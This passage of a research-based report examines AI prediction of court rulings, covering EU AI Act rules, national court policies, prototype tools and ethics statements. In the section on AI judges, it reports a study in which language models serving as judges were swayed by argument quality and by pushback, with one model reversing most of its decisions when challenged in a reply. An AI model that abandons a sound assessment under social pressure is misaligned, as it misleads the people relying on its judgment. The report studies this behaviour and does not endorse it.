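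The other warning is that the law could become brittle. A power cut or cyberattack could stop a legal system that relies on one piece of software. An automated system could also apply a bad new rule to thousands of contracts or property sales before anyone had time to challenge it.

Valvoda and colleagues conclude that automating lawyers is less dangerous than automating judges, partly because lawyers don't make law and work for competing firms. They underestimate how much judges depend on lawyers. The court in *Elisa B.* could make a new rule only because someone had brought the case. Valvoda and colleagues acknowledge that one or two suppliers could come to dominate the market for lawyers' tools, in which case competition between firms would offer little protection.

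### Haven't lawyers always made forecasts?

Lawyers advised clients on their chances long before computers, and Holmes argued in 1897 that law is a prediction of what courts will do. Prediction also harmed unusual claims before software was involved. In research from 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues found that American employment lawyers thought discrimination claims were hard to win and were moving to disputes over unpaid wages. Even people with good discrimination claims could not find a lawyer. These lawyers relied on intuition, and some of those clients might have fared better with an accurate model.

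Many lawyers may now rely on the same forecast, which could make it harder for a client with an unusual claim to find representation. Suppose that each of ten lawyers independently has a 20% chance of accepting such a claim. A client who asks all ten has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of finding someone. If all ten follow a single score that has a 20% chance of being favourable, the client's chance is only 20%. The software may be no worse than the average lawyer, but the client can no longer get an independent second opinion. This is the strongest reason to take the warning about centralised power seriously, and it suggests that several competing models would do less harm than one very good one.

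Christopher Markou, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, makes a more fundamental objection in the article *Judged in Advance*. He argues that prediction erases the difference between anticipation and judgment, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026). Normally, people act, a court judges what they did, and its public reasons settle what the law meant. Once forecasts guide the choice of cases, settlements and strategy, they come before the judgment in practice, and managing expectations replaces giving reasons. Markou thinks this threatens legal freedom itself, "the space in which one acts first and is judged later".

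This describes the customer with the unusual claim fairly well. Her dispute ends with a score of 20%, and no court explains why she deserved so little. But the two sides in the first row of the table also acted on forecasts, made without software, and their only problem was that the forecasts were bad. People also need to anticipate judgments to obey the law. Lon Fuller, a philosopher Markou draws on, thought law should be consistent and understandable for that reason.

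Markou's objection therefore applies more strongly to forecasts that replace rulings than to forecasting itself. A landlord and tenant lose little by settling a routine dispute over a deposit, because courts have already explained the law. But if courts stop receiving disputes about questions they have never answered, nobody will get a court's reasoning on those questions. Researchers could measure whether this is happening, for example by checking whether law firms accept fewer unusual claims after they buy a prediction tool.

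### AI judges and the quality of argument

A forecast also depends on how well each side presents its case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much this matters when a language model acts as the judge. They used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer.

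Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty set-ups of other or the same models acted as judges. In each trial, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from different advocates. There were 24,000 trials. Because every advocate argued both sides at random, each should have won half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference. For two advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, Suttle and Lillis define

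persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25, the amount by which its win rate exceeds 50%.

All 20 judges were persuadable. The stronger advocate won 58–71% of trials on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90%. With the large commercial models as judges, the range was 66–79%.

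A low persuadability score is not always a good sign. One set-up of the small model GPT-5 nano seemed among the hardest to persuade, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two arguments, so it was closer to guessing than to thinking independently. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11% of trials, and some of those changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, since its answers also varied a little when it received no arguments.

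Suttle and Lillis tested whether the model judges were responding to legal substance or style. Giving an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case helped it in all eight comparisons, but usually only slightly. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the model judges were reacting partly to qualities that the graduates did not consider important.

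The experiment did not include human judges, whom a skilful lawyer can also influence, so it cannot show that AI judges are worse. The percentages also do not apply to easy cases. In Scottish Legal News' *Study*, Suttle says that the parties' arguments would be pointless if a judge could not be persuaded, but that judges should not be "swayed by an especially skilled advocate".

A claimant who asks a chatbot about their own case and dislikes the forecast may be able to argue some models into a better one, even though the claim is no stronger. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11–18% of trials when it received an argument for the other side together with the facts, but in 55–66% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 changed its decision in only 6–11% of trials when the argument came as a reply.

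The effect on a party with poor representation depends largely on who has access to which tools. The advocates in the experiment were all software, and the gap was smallest between two strong models, Claude and Gemini. If everyone could use a good model to write their arguments, some of the advantage of an expensive lawyer would disappear. If only one side can, that side gains an advantage before a persuadable judge. Suppose the customer's claim for 100,000 is evenly balanced, but the company argues better and wins 70% of such cases before an AI judge. Her chance of winning is then 30%, and a trial is worth 15,000 to her. Based on an accurate forecast, she should accept the company's offer of 20,000.

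## What do laws and court rules require?

Few laws mention the prediction of court decisions. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which depend mainly on who will use the prediction. A developer who builds a tool for judges will have to meet strict requirements from December 2027, but can sell the same tool to lawyers, insurers or litigation funders without meeting most of them. Courts elsewhere are writing their own policies, which range from a proposed ban on outcome prediction in India to plans for sentencing tools in South Korea.

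### Tools for judges under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans a few uses of AI and lists others as "high-risk". Courts may use high-risk systems, but they and the developers must take precautions. The list includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts (Annex III, point 8(a)).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify some court tools as high-risk, such as a program that drafts rulings, or one that finds similar past cases and suggests text for a decision based on how they ended. A tool that reads the facts of a case and picks the relevant precedents is also high-risk, but a database that lets judges search by keyword is not. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and has no formal timetable for adopting it,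 according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

The European Commission takes a broad view of what it means to assist a judge. The system need not recommend a decision, as long as its help is relevant to the judge's decision-making. On that reading, point 8(a) almost certainly covers a tool that shows a judge a predicted ruling, although none of the Commission's examples is a tool that outputs only a prediction. A developer could still argue that such a tool falls outside point 8(a), because a model that adds up word frequencies neither interprets the law nor applies it. Bex and Prakken's objection that a prediction gives a judge no legal reason would support that argument.

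The EU AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, so a developer cannot avoid the high-risk category by requiring a judge to review every output. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do minor tasks, such as sorting new claims into contract and inheritance cases. If the same system also recommends which claims are admissible, it loses the exemption, even if court staff check each recommendation. A system that moved cases likely to succeed to the front of a national court's queue, as Aletras and colleagues proposed for the European Court of Human Rights, would probably be high-risk for the same reason.

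Another exemption in Article 6(3) is relevant to alerts like those in Chinese courts. It covers systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that searches last year's sentences for anomalies might qualify, but one that warns a judge about a draft sentence probably would not, because its purpose is to make the judge reconsider.

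No exemption applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as behaviour or work performance. A sentencing tool that considers a defendant's job and criminal record would very likely do this, and an alert that compares one judge's record with another's might too.

### What developers and courts would have to do

Several of the duties address problems that researchers have found in prediction systems. Developers must examine their training and test data for bias, and the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where people will use the system. For example, a developer who had tested a model only on the facts sections of finished judgments would struggle to show that those data suit use by a judge who has the case file but has not yet written the facts.

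Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that developers would otherwise have to avoid. The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act extend the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Developers must also state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum and does not require a comparison with a simple baseline. A company could therefore advertise 87% accuracy for a court without mentioning that one side wins there 85% of the time. Finally, developers must design the system so that users can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard the output.

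A court that uses a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. The court must tell litigants that it is using the system on their case and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Anyone whose rights are affected by the resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Fassi (2026) argues in *IA à haut risque* that these amount to duties to produce evidence, so organisations need to prepare before the rules take effect.

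For this category, the developer checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before a court uses it. A court that wants an independent test of the accuracy figure will have to arrange one.

### When the rules take effect

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The rules for point 8(a) and the rest of Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027.

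Systems already on the market by then will have longer to comply. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to an existing system only once its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amending law clarified the scope of this provision. The 2024 Act set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for existing systems intended for public authorities. A court that installs an existing product in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before the high-risk rules apply.

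### The same forecast in other hands

Parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a court, so the European Commission places their tools outside point 8(a). The same reasoning excludes litigation funders' tools. Annex III covers insurance software only for pricing and assessing risk in life and health insurance, so it does not include an insurer's forecast of what a lawsuit will cost.

The table applies the draft guidelines to a single forecast in the hands of different users.

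| Who uses the forecast | High-risk under point 8(a)? |
|---|---|
| Judge | Yes |
| Expert whom the court has instructed to analyse the case | Probably |
| Expert whom one party has hired | No |
| Arbitrator whose award binds the parties | Yes |
| Mediator seeking a voluntary, non-binding agreement | No |
| Prosecutor | Depends on the prosecutor's independence and the tool's purpose |
| Litigant, lawyer, insurer or funder | No |

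The Romanian bank's tool for predicting which customers will lose in court is therefore outside the high-risk rules, although it could affect how the bank treats hundreds of people. The AI Act gives those customers no right to learn that the bank has scored their claims, or how accurate the scores are.

The gap for prosecutors is more surprising, because they are the group in which Wu and Lin observed anchoring. The Commission generally places them under the law enforcement part of Annex III, which lists matters such as the reliability of evidence, reoffending and the profiling of suspects but does not mention predicted sentences. A sentencing tool like Shanghai's "206" system could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules if a European prosecutor used it, unless it counted as profiling or the prosecutor was independent enough to be a judicial authority.

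The requirements for arbitrators and mediators depend on whether the procedure has legal effects. A procedure has legal effects even if its outcome binds only one side, for example where a trader must accept an ombudsman's decision but the consumer can refuse it. Separately, EU rules on consumer disputes require a dispute body to tell the parties when it uses automated means in deciding a case, and let the parties ask for a person to review the outcome.

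### Decisions made by software alone

The GDPR also protects people, whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it.

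Suppose a European litigation funder's software rejects a woman's claim and no employee sees it. The decision is fully automated, but it is unclear whether it is significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. She can still sue, which suggests that it is not. However, the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision, and a person who cannot afford a trial without funding is in a similar position. If Article 22 does apply, the funder must rely on one of its exceptions. A small company with the same claim would not have this protection, because the GDPR covers only individuals.

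A funder does not necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. By analogy, a company that sells forecasts could be responsible under Article 22 if funders routinely follow its scores.

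Article 22 has much less effect on courts. A judge who reads the file and considers the prediction along with everything else has not left the decision to software. The SCHUFA reasoning might apply to a judge who nearly always follows the prediction, but data-protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial role. A separate EU directive contains a similar rule for criminal cases, which allows automated decisions if a national law authorises them and provides safeguards.

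### The Council of Europe's charter

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, addressed prediction more directly in 2018. Its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems with five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. The charter is not binding, but its appendix sorts uses of AI by how cautious courts should be about them.

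The charter encourages better searches of case law. It accepts tools that help draw up compensation scales for some civil disputes, if developers take considerable care over their methods. It treats judge profiling and the prediction of court decisions as more doubtful uses that need more scientific study first.

The charter's strongest warning, "the most extreme reservations", covers two uses. The first is profiling individuals in criminal cases, where the charter's main concern is software that scores the risk of reoffending. The second is what it calls a "quantity-based norm", in which a system shows judges what all the other judges have decided and pushes them to conform. Predicting a sentence from the defendant's personal details could fall under the first use, and a deviation alert closely fits the second.

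The charter predates chatbots that can write a legal analysis, but the Council of Europe's later guidelines on generative AI in courts still require tools to comply with it. The Council also wants these tools deployed under public control.

### Where the research exemption ends

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market. So a university team can train a model on old judgments, test it and publish the results without meeting the high-risk requirements. The team must still comply with the GDPR when it handles case texts.

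The first part of the exemption depends on the word "solely". Medvedeva and McBride give the example of ADELE, an academic website that predicts the outcome of value-added tax claims. The site is hard to fit under this part of the exemption. If members of the public consult it about their own disputes, it has a purpose beyond research, and its developers could no longer rely on the exemption. It would still not be high-risk, because judges are not its intended users.

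A prototype can also change category without its authors doing anything. Suppose that researchers post a sentencing model online, labeled for research only, and a court downloads it and shows the output to judges. The label is evidence of what the researchers intended, unless their own publicity contradicts it. But the court has given the model a new purpose, so the court could take on a developer's duties as well as its own. Those duties include documenting the training data, and few courts have the staff to do that for a model someone else built.

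Testing in real conditions is outside the exemption too. The French family judges who tested JurisData Analytics used it on live cases. A developer running a similar test of a high-risk system under the Act could use the procedure in Article 60, which requires a testing plan approved by the national authority, registration, and informed consent from the people taking part. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, so the five-month French test would have been within the limit.

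The consent rule is harder to apply in a courtroom. It is unclear whether the study's participants are the judges who see the predictions, the litigants in their cases, or both. If litigants must consent, those who distrust software will tend to refuse, and the study may not show how the tool would work across all of a court's cases.

### Five national approaches

India's proposed rules contain the clearest ban. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. Regulation 16 would bar courts from deploying AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". The Court published the draft in June and took comments until mid-July. In late November, the Indian newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft.

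The ban on outcome prediction is weaker than the "absolute" prohibitions listed in Regulation 20, which no authority may relax. The ban is part of a different regulation, which creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI. The duty to report violations, and the AI committee's power to suspend a system in response, refer only to Regulation 20. The Supreme Court of India could easily fix this in the final version by moving the ban to Regulation 20.

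The Indian draft also treats sentencing inconsistently. It prohibits scores that estimate whether someone will reoffend or fail to appear in court, as well as any prediction of a party's future conduct. But it allows AI output on "adjudicative or sentencing questions" if a human judge treats it as advisory. A tool that produces a sentence of 14 months is banned if the figure counts as a prediction of the outcome, but might be lawful if the developer calls it a suggestion. The High Court in the state of Gujarat avoided this problem by excluding AI from all judicial decision-making, including bail and sentencing, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

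South Korea is moving towards using AI in sentencing. In December 2025, its Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending (Choi and Oh, 2026). Four months earlier, the judiciary's advisory panel had recommended introducing AI gradually to support criminal trials and sentencing. MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025) reports the panel's two conditions: someone must verify that the technology is fair and reliable, and judges must have the final say.

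Choi and Oh doubt that Korean research on judgment prediction is ready for deployment. They reviewed the country's work and found no study written jointly by an engineer and a lawyer, and no legal study that evaluated a Korean model. They propose developing models whose workings lawyers can understand before any are deployed. They also want researchers to predict guilt, the applicable law and the sentence separately, because Korean criminal procedure treats them as distinct stages. This would matter to a judge, because a predicted two-year sentence that assumes guilt doesn't help the judge decide whether the defendant is guilty.

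In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on the use of AI in the judicial field. Under the opinion, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and its output is for reference only. Users may choose whether to accept its help and may stop using it at any time. The opinion also supports tools that recommend similar cases and warn of rulings that deviate from the norm.

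French courts have shown little interest in prediction. In October 2026 the Cour de cassation adopted an AI ethics charter intended to go beyond regulatory requirements and reflect the court's particular role, according to its *IA : la Cour se dote d’une charte éthique* (2026). Vie publique's *IA et justice* (2025) reports that, about a year and a half earlier, the court's working group had not identified decision support as a need. The court has instead used AI to anonymise rulings, send appeals to the right chamber and look for inconsistencies in case law. A separate report for the justice ministry, available from Vie publique, found no reason for the ministry to pursue "predictive justice" for now.

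French data-protection law goes further by barring courts from basing a decision that involves judging someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality. This would rule out basing a criminal sentence on many kinds of personal score, but it would probably not cover a forecast of damages based on the facts of an accident. The ban on profiling judges is a separate rule.

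England and Wales leave the question largely to individual judges. The judiciary's guidance of October 2025 has no specific rule on predicting rulings. It advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning, and it makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. It also says that judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so the parties might never find out if a judge went against the advice by asking a chatbot for a forecast.

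The policies differ in what they allow and in how firmly they commit the courts.

| Country | Predicted outcomes for judges | Suggested sentences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Banned | Allowed as advice | Draft regulations |
| South Korea | Left open | Planned, with judges' final review | Adopted roadmap |
| China | Allowed as support, including deviation alerts | Allowed as support | Supreme court opinion in force |
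| France | Not among the top court's stated needs | Limited by data-protection law | Charter adopted in 2026; older legislation |
| England and Wales | Left open, but legal analysis by AI discouraged | Left open | Guidance |

### An American judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI

A lawsuit in Nevada tested what a litigant can do if a judge relies too much on AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his family case, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI for a ruling. Judges in the United States are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegated everything to AI had acted without jurisdiction.

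The federal court dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* on 12 August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute concerned a case before the judge. Phillips had cited no authority showing that the judge lacked jurisdiction. The test therefore depended on the kind of act the judge performed, not on how she reached her conclusion.

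The court decided only that Phillips could not sue Judge Parlade for allegedly using AI. The same reasoning would protect a judge who copied a predicted sentence from being sued. The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that the court also did not rule that such use would be lawful.

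The litigant can still appeal the ruling or complain to the body that disciplines judges. In an unrelated West Virginia case, a judge who led a search party was censured and fined, according to the Institute for Justice (2022). A federal trial court also refused her immunity, because searching is not a judge's job.

Neither route works well for someone who only suspects that a judge followed a prediction. An appeal court normally looks for mistakes in the ruling and its reasons, which the judge may have written after seeing the prediction. Unless judges must disclose or record their use of AI, a litigant will seldom have evidence to present.

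### Private use, enforcement and chatbots

Even where rules exist, it is unclear how anyone would enforce them. Under the AI Act, data-protection authorities will generally supervise the systems that courts use, but they must not interfere with judges' work on cases. They can more easily ask a developer for its test results than ask a judge why she followed a prediction. Often no rule applies to private users. For example, a defendant who bases a low settlement offer on a forecast has no general duty to tell the other side about the forecast, and the settlement may be confidential.

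General-purpose chatbots are the hardest case, because the high-risk rules depend on what the developer intends a system to be used for. A company that sells a chatbot for everyday writing and research has not built a tool for judges, even if the chatbot can predict rulings. A court that officially adopted the chatbot for that purpose could take on the responsibilities of a high-risk system's developer. If a judge pasted the facts of a case into a personal chatbot account, the same rules might apply in theory, but neither the company nor the court would know.

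Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk as a tool for influencing votes if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice. AI companies could likewise stop their chatbots from predicting the outcome of a user's pending case. That would keep judges from relying on those predictions, but it would also take a cheap source of information away from people who cannot afford a lawyer. A warning about accuracy would be less drastic, but only providers of high-risk systems must state a measured accuracy, so a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction case has no right to that figure.

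## What is the case for building such systems but not deploying them?

The strictest rules do not cover most predictions that people obtain outside court, so much depends on the limits that developers set for themselves. Several research groups build prototypes, publish the scores and state that courts should not use these systems. Researchers can still learn from the prototypes how judges write and how language models fail, without anyone relying on the output in a real case.

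### What researchers write in their ethics statements

Santosh and colleagues wrote that their 2022 paper on irrelevant cues "does not advocate for the practical use of such systems". Santosh, Perez San Blas and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Dependency and Contrastive Learning for Case Outcome Classification*, took the same position on adoption by courts because of the earlier finding that models rely on signals that predict the outcome but have no legal relevance. They treat the task as a benchmark for comparing methods of processing legal text.

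Not advocating deployment is a weaker position than opposing it. The 2022 paper also suggests that experts may come to value such models if developers can explain them and build them into decision support for suitable tasks. The 2023 statement adds that developers would first have to check whether any such tool's error rates differ between groups.

Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, go further and name two uses they consider unethical: scoring the risk posed by detainees in the United States, and sentencing criminals in China. Like Bex and Prakken, they reject the comparison with software that detects cancer. Whether a tumour is there doesn't depend on what the doctor thinks, but a ruling depends on a judge, who may even defy precedent to reach what seems the right result. This argument is strong against replacing judges,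 their main concern, but weaker against giving a lawyer a forecast, because the lawyer wants to know what the judge will do, and the ruling will show whether the forecast was right.

Niklaus and colleagues, who work with Swiss judgments, would deploy such systems only to assist human experts, with notices about the systems' limitations. Their examples are scholars doing research and professionals who want to forecast a case or judge how complex it is. They also hope to "democratize law" and to help people build tools for legal professionals and laypeople. Under their restriction, however, a tenant without a lawyer could not use the system directly.

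Yang and colleagues intend LegalEvolver, their system for Chinese criminal cases, "solely for research". They rule out using it as legal advice or in place of lawyers and judges, because it can inherit errors and social biases from its data and from the language models behind it. They also say deployment would require validation in the relevant jurisdiction, privacy safeguards, a bias assessment and human oversight. They set no standard for any of these requirements, so a system that predicts the right prison term about a quarter of the time could pass or fail depending on who validates it.

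Some of these reasons could stop applying. Better models might not rely on irrelevant cues, and a lawyer can supply the expertise that a litigant lacks. But if no ruling is correct independently of the judge who makes it, technical progress will never justify letting an AI system decide cases.

### The argument in five premises

Together with the criticisms made by Medvedeva and McBride and others, these statements support an argument with five premises:

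1. Nobody has shown that the systems forecast well enough from the documents their users will have.
2. An error can cost someone their liberty, home or livelihood, and that person may have no way to contest it.
3. The systems do not give legal reasons that anyone has checked for soundness.
4. Legal practitioners would gain little from the predictions.
5. Some of the harm falls on other litigants or on the law itself, where the user will not notice it.

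If all five premises are true, researchers may build and study prototypes but should not offer them to people with real cases. However, the premises do not apply equally to everyone who might use a prediction.

| Premise | Judges | Lawyers | Litigants without a lawyer | Would better forecasts remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unproven accuracy | Applies | Applies | Applies | Yes |
| 2. Grave errors that are hard to contest | Applies | Applies less, since a lawyer can check a forecast and discard it | Applies | Partly: errors would be rarer but no easier to contest |
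| 3. No sound legal reasons | Applies | Hardly applies, since lawyers supply their own | Applies | No |
| 4. Little benefit | Applies, since judges have the whole file | Applies in part | Hardly applies | Mostly |
| 5. Harm the user does not see | Applies | Applies | Applies if many people use the same system | No, and wider use could make it worse |

The case against letting judges use these systems would still hold if the systems became much more accurate. The case against letting lawyers use them is mainly that no one has proved they forecast well, so it would lose most of its force if someone did. Litigants without a lawyer are the hardest group to decide about, because they have the most to gain from a forecast but are the least able to recognise a bad one.

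### Claims that fail are the hardest to predict

Litigants most need to be warned about claims that will fail, but prediction models have been especially poor at identifying them. Valvoda and colleagues trained models on the facts sections of ECtHR judgments to predict, for each article of the Convention, whether the Court had found a violation or rejected the claim. Ordinary models reached an F1 of 75 out of 100 for violations but only 10 for rejected claims, where random guessing scored 11. The researchers then built a model that first predicts which articles a lawyer would invoke and then whether each claim succeeds. It scored 24 on rejected claims.

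The dataset contained more rejected claims than successful ones for Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, yet the ordinary models did not identify a single rejected claim correctly. A shortage of examples therefore does not explain the gap. Valvoda and colleagues suspect that the Court usually rejects a claim by explaining how it differs from earlier successful ones, so rejected claims have little in common with each other.

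The researchers' example is *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, in which the authorities placed children in foster care after their religious parents had caned them. The parents complained that this violated their right to family life, but the Court disagreed. The case superficially resembles another about religion, family violence and state intervention in which the Court did find a violation. The best ordinary models predicted the wrong outcome in *Wetjen*. The new model predicted the right one, but the researchers concede that it had not learned anything about the law itself.

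Newer language models are much better at explaining how two cases differ, but Liu and colleagues found a similar lean towards claimants in general-purpose models from 2024.

### Explanations that nobody has checked

Medvedeva and McBride argue that a useful explanation must be grounded in law, concern a prediction of a future judgment, and have been evaluated for soundness by a suitable method. In 2023, they knew of no system that met all three requirements.

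They do not require such explanations for every user, since a lawyer can explain the likely outcome to a client without the software's help. But a person without a lawyer cannot make sense of an unexplained prediction. If a court used a system to decide cases, the losing party would also need legal reasons to challenge the result.

Older systems that follow the structure of legal rules can give proper legal reasons, but they rely on the user to supply part of the decision. Medvedeva and McBride describe one by Collenette and colleagues that works through a decision tree on the right to a fair trial. Before the system can output a result, the user has to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority.

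Language models can write out their reasoning without such help. In *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, Medvedeva (2025) warns that their explanations can be "persuasive but legally empty". Some researchers score these explanations with ROUGE, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference text. If a court wrote "The claim fails because the employer gave no notice" and a model wrote "The claim succeeds because the employer gave no notice", eight of the nine words would match, and the model would score 89% for an explanation that reaches the opposite conclusion. Experts could judge the reasoning properly, but Medvedeva acknowledges that this is expensive, subjective and impractical on a large scale.

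### Do practitioners want predictions?

Mahari and colleagues reviewed papers that cite a well-known overview of language technology in law and found that judgment prediction was the most common aim, pursued in 20% of them. They nevertheless class it among the applications that fail to help practitioners. They also draw on a survey of more than 50 senior lawyers from 17 countries about where language technology would be valuable to their firms. The lawyers identified drafting documents, reviewing documents and legal research among the critical tasks.

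The survey took place in a Harvard programme for law firm leaders, and Mahari and colleagues do not claim that it represents the profession. It can't show what a tenant or an injured worker would find useful. The researchers accept that predictions might help with small disputes that would otherwise never reach a court, or help a litigant plan for the habits of a particular judge, a use that France prohibits.

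Lawyers advise on likely outcomes, but Medvedeva and McBride point out that they rarely give a plain "win" or "lose" and also warn that the court may not accept the client's account or that the law may change. A percentage without those qualifications is less useful than it looks. Still, litigation funders and insurers already pay for forecasts, so the fourth premise is too strong as a claim about everyone who works with lawsuits.

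The fifth premise is harder to test. Medvedeva and McBride fear that judges who align their rulings with predictions would lose skill, and that people would come to value legal reasoning less. Lawyers might also choose their strategy for reasons unrelated to the merits of a case. These effects would build up over years and across thousands of cases, so neither a benchmark nor a short pilot study would detect them.

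### Does a disclaimer restrain anyone?

Researchers who publish a prototype can say how people should use it, but they usually can't tell how people actually use it. Two prototypes that anyone could open in a browser show the difference between a written warning and a limit built into the system.

JURI SAYS is a website that compares predictions with actual ECtHR rulings. Each month the system trains a new model on earlier cases and predicts that month's rulings from the summaries the Court had sent to governments (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *JURI SAYS*). The site shows the probability of the predicted outcome and highlights the sentences most associated with a violation or with no violation. The researchers reported an accuracy of 75% and described the site as a platform "for legal professionals". Their paper contains no warning against use by courts.

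*JURI SAYS*, a review by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, quotes the system's home page as stating that making the system available did not mean its creators wanted it to replace judges, a question on which they had "a very strong opinion".

The site's design was probably a better safeguard than the warning. When COHUBICOL examined it in October 2021, the site published predictions only after the Court had ruled, although the method could also have produced them for pending cases. A judge or an applicant could therefore see how well the system had done in the past but could not look up a forecast for an undecided case. Visitors could also see the accuracy vary from month to month. Some variation is expected by chance. If the Court decided 40 cases in a month, a system with a true accuracy of 75% could easily score anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

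By contrast, ADELE's *Deliverable 4.3* (2023) describes the final version of its website for Italian and Bulgarian tax cases as freely accessible to anyone. According to the project's website, the prediction module estimates the likely outcome of a party's request from earlier case law. Medvedeva and McBride objected that nobody had trained or tested the module on claims written by users.

ADELE's developers also meant it to help judges. The project's training manual, *Deliverable 5.1*, describes how the tool may support judges in court proceedings. The Centre for Judicial Cooperation lists a reduced workload for the courts among the expected effects and describes plans to test the tool with specialised users in both countries. Because of this stated purpose, ADELE would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if its developers still offered it to judges when the rules take effect,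 even though the public could use it too.

IRCAI's *ADELE Pilot Tool* lists ADELE as a tool for the judiciary and cites as its source a catalogue kept by the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. A catalogue entry is not an endorsement, and in its 2018 charter the same commission called for more research before courts use predictions. But a court official who saw the entry could easily assume the tool is ready for use.

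Readers can also miss the warnings that researchers give about their work. Legal Futures reported the 2016 ECtHR study under the headline "The robot judge", although the article included a statement by the study's lead author that AI would not replace judges. Yang and colleagues link to LegalEvolver's code on the first page of their paper but put the restriction to research use in the ethics statement near the end, so someone who follows the link may never read the restriction.

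### DataJust

The French justice ministry abandoned one such system, DataJust, before anyone could rely on it. A decree of March 2020 allowed the ministry to spend two years developing the algorithm, which would extract information from appeal-court rulings on compensation for bodily injury. The ministry wanted to produce an indicative scale of awards that would inform judges and help victims and insurers to settle.

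The ministry's developers worked on the extraction software, but the project never produced a tool for judges or the public. Lawyers and victims' groups objected that an official scale would draw awards towards the average and use sensitive health data. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected legal challenges to the decree at the end of 2021. The ministry still abandoned the project a few weeks later, reportedly because injury cases involve so many factors that an unbiased system would have needed far more data and staff than the ministry was willing to commit.

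DataJust therefore failed on the first premise, before anyone could test the wider objections. Two people with the same broken wrist may deserve very different compensation if one is a violinist, and a model needs many similar rulings to learn what that difference is worth. The ministry could stop the project with little disruption because no court depended on the system yet.

### Objections to holding the systems back

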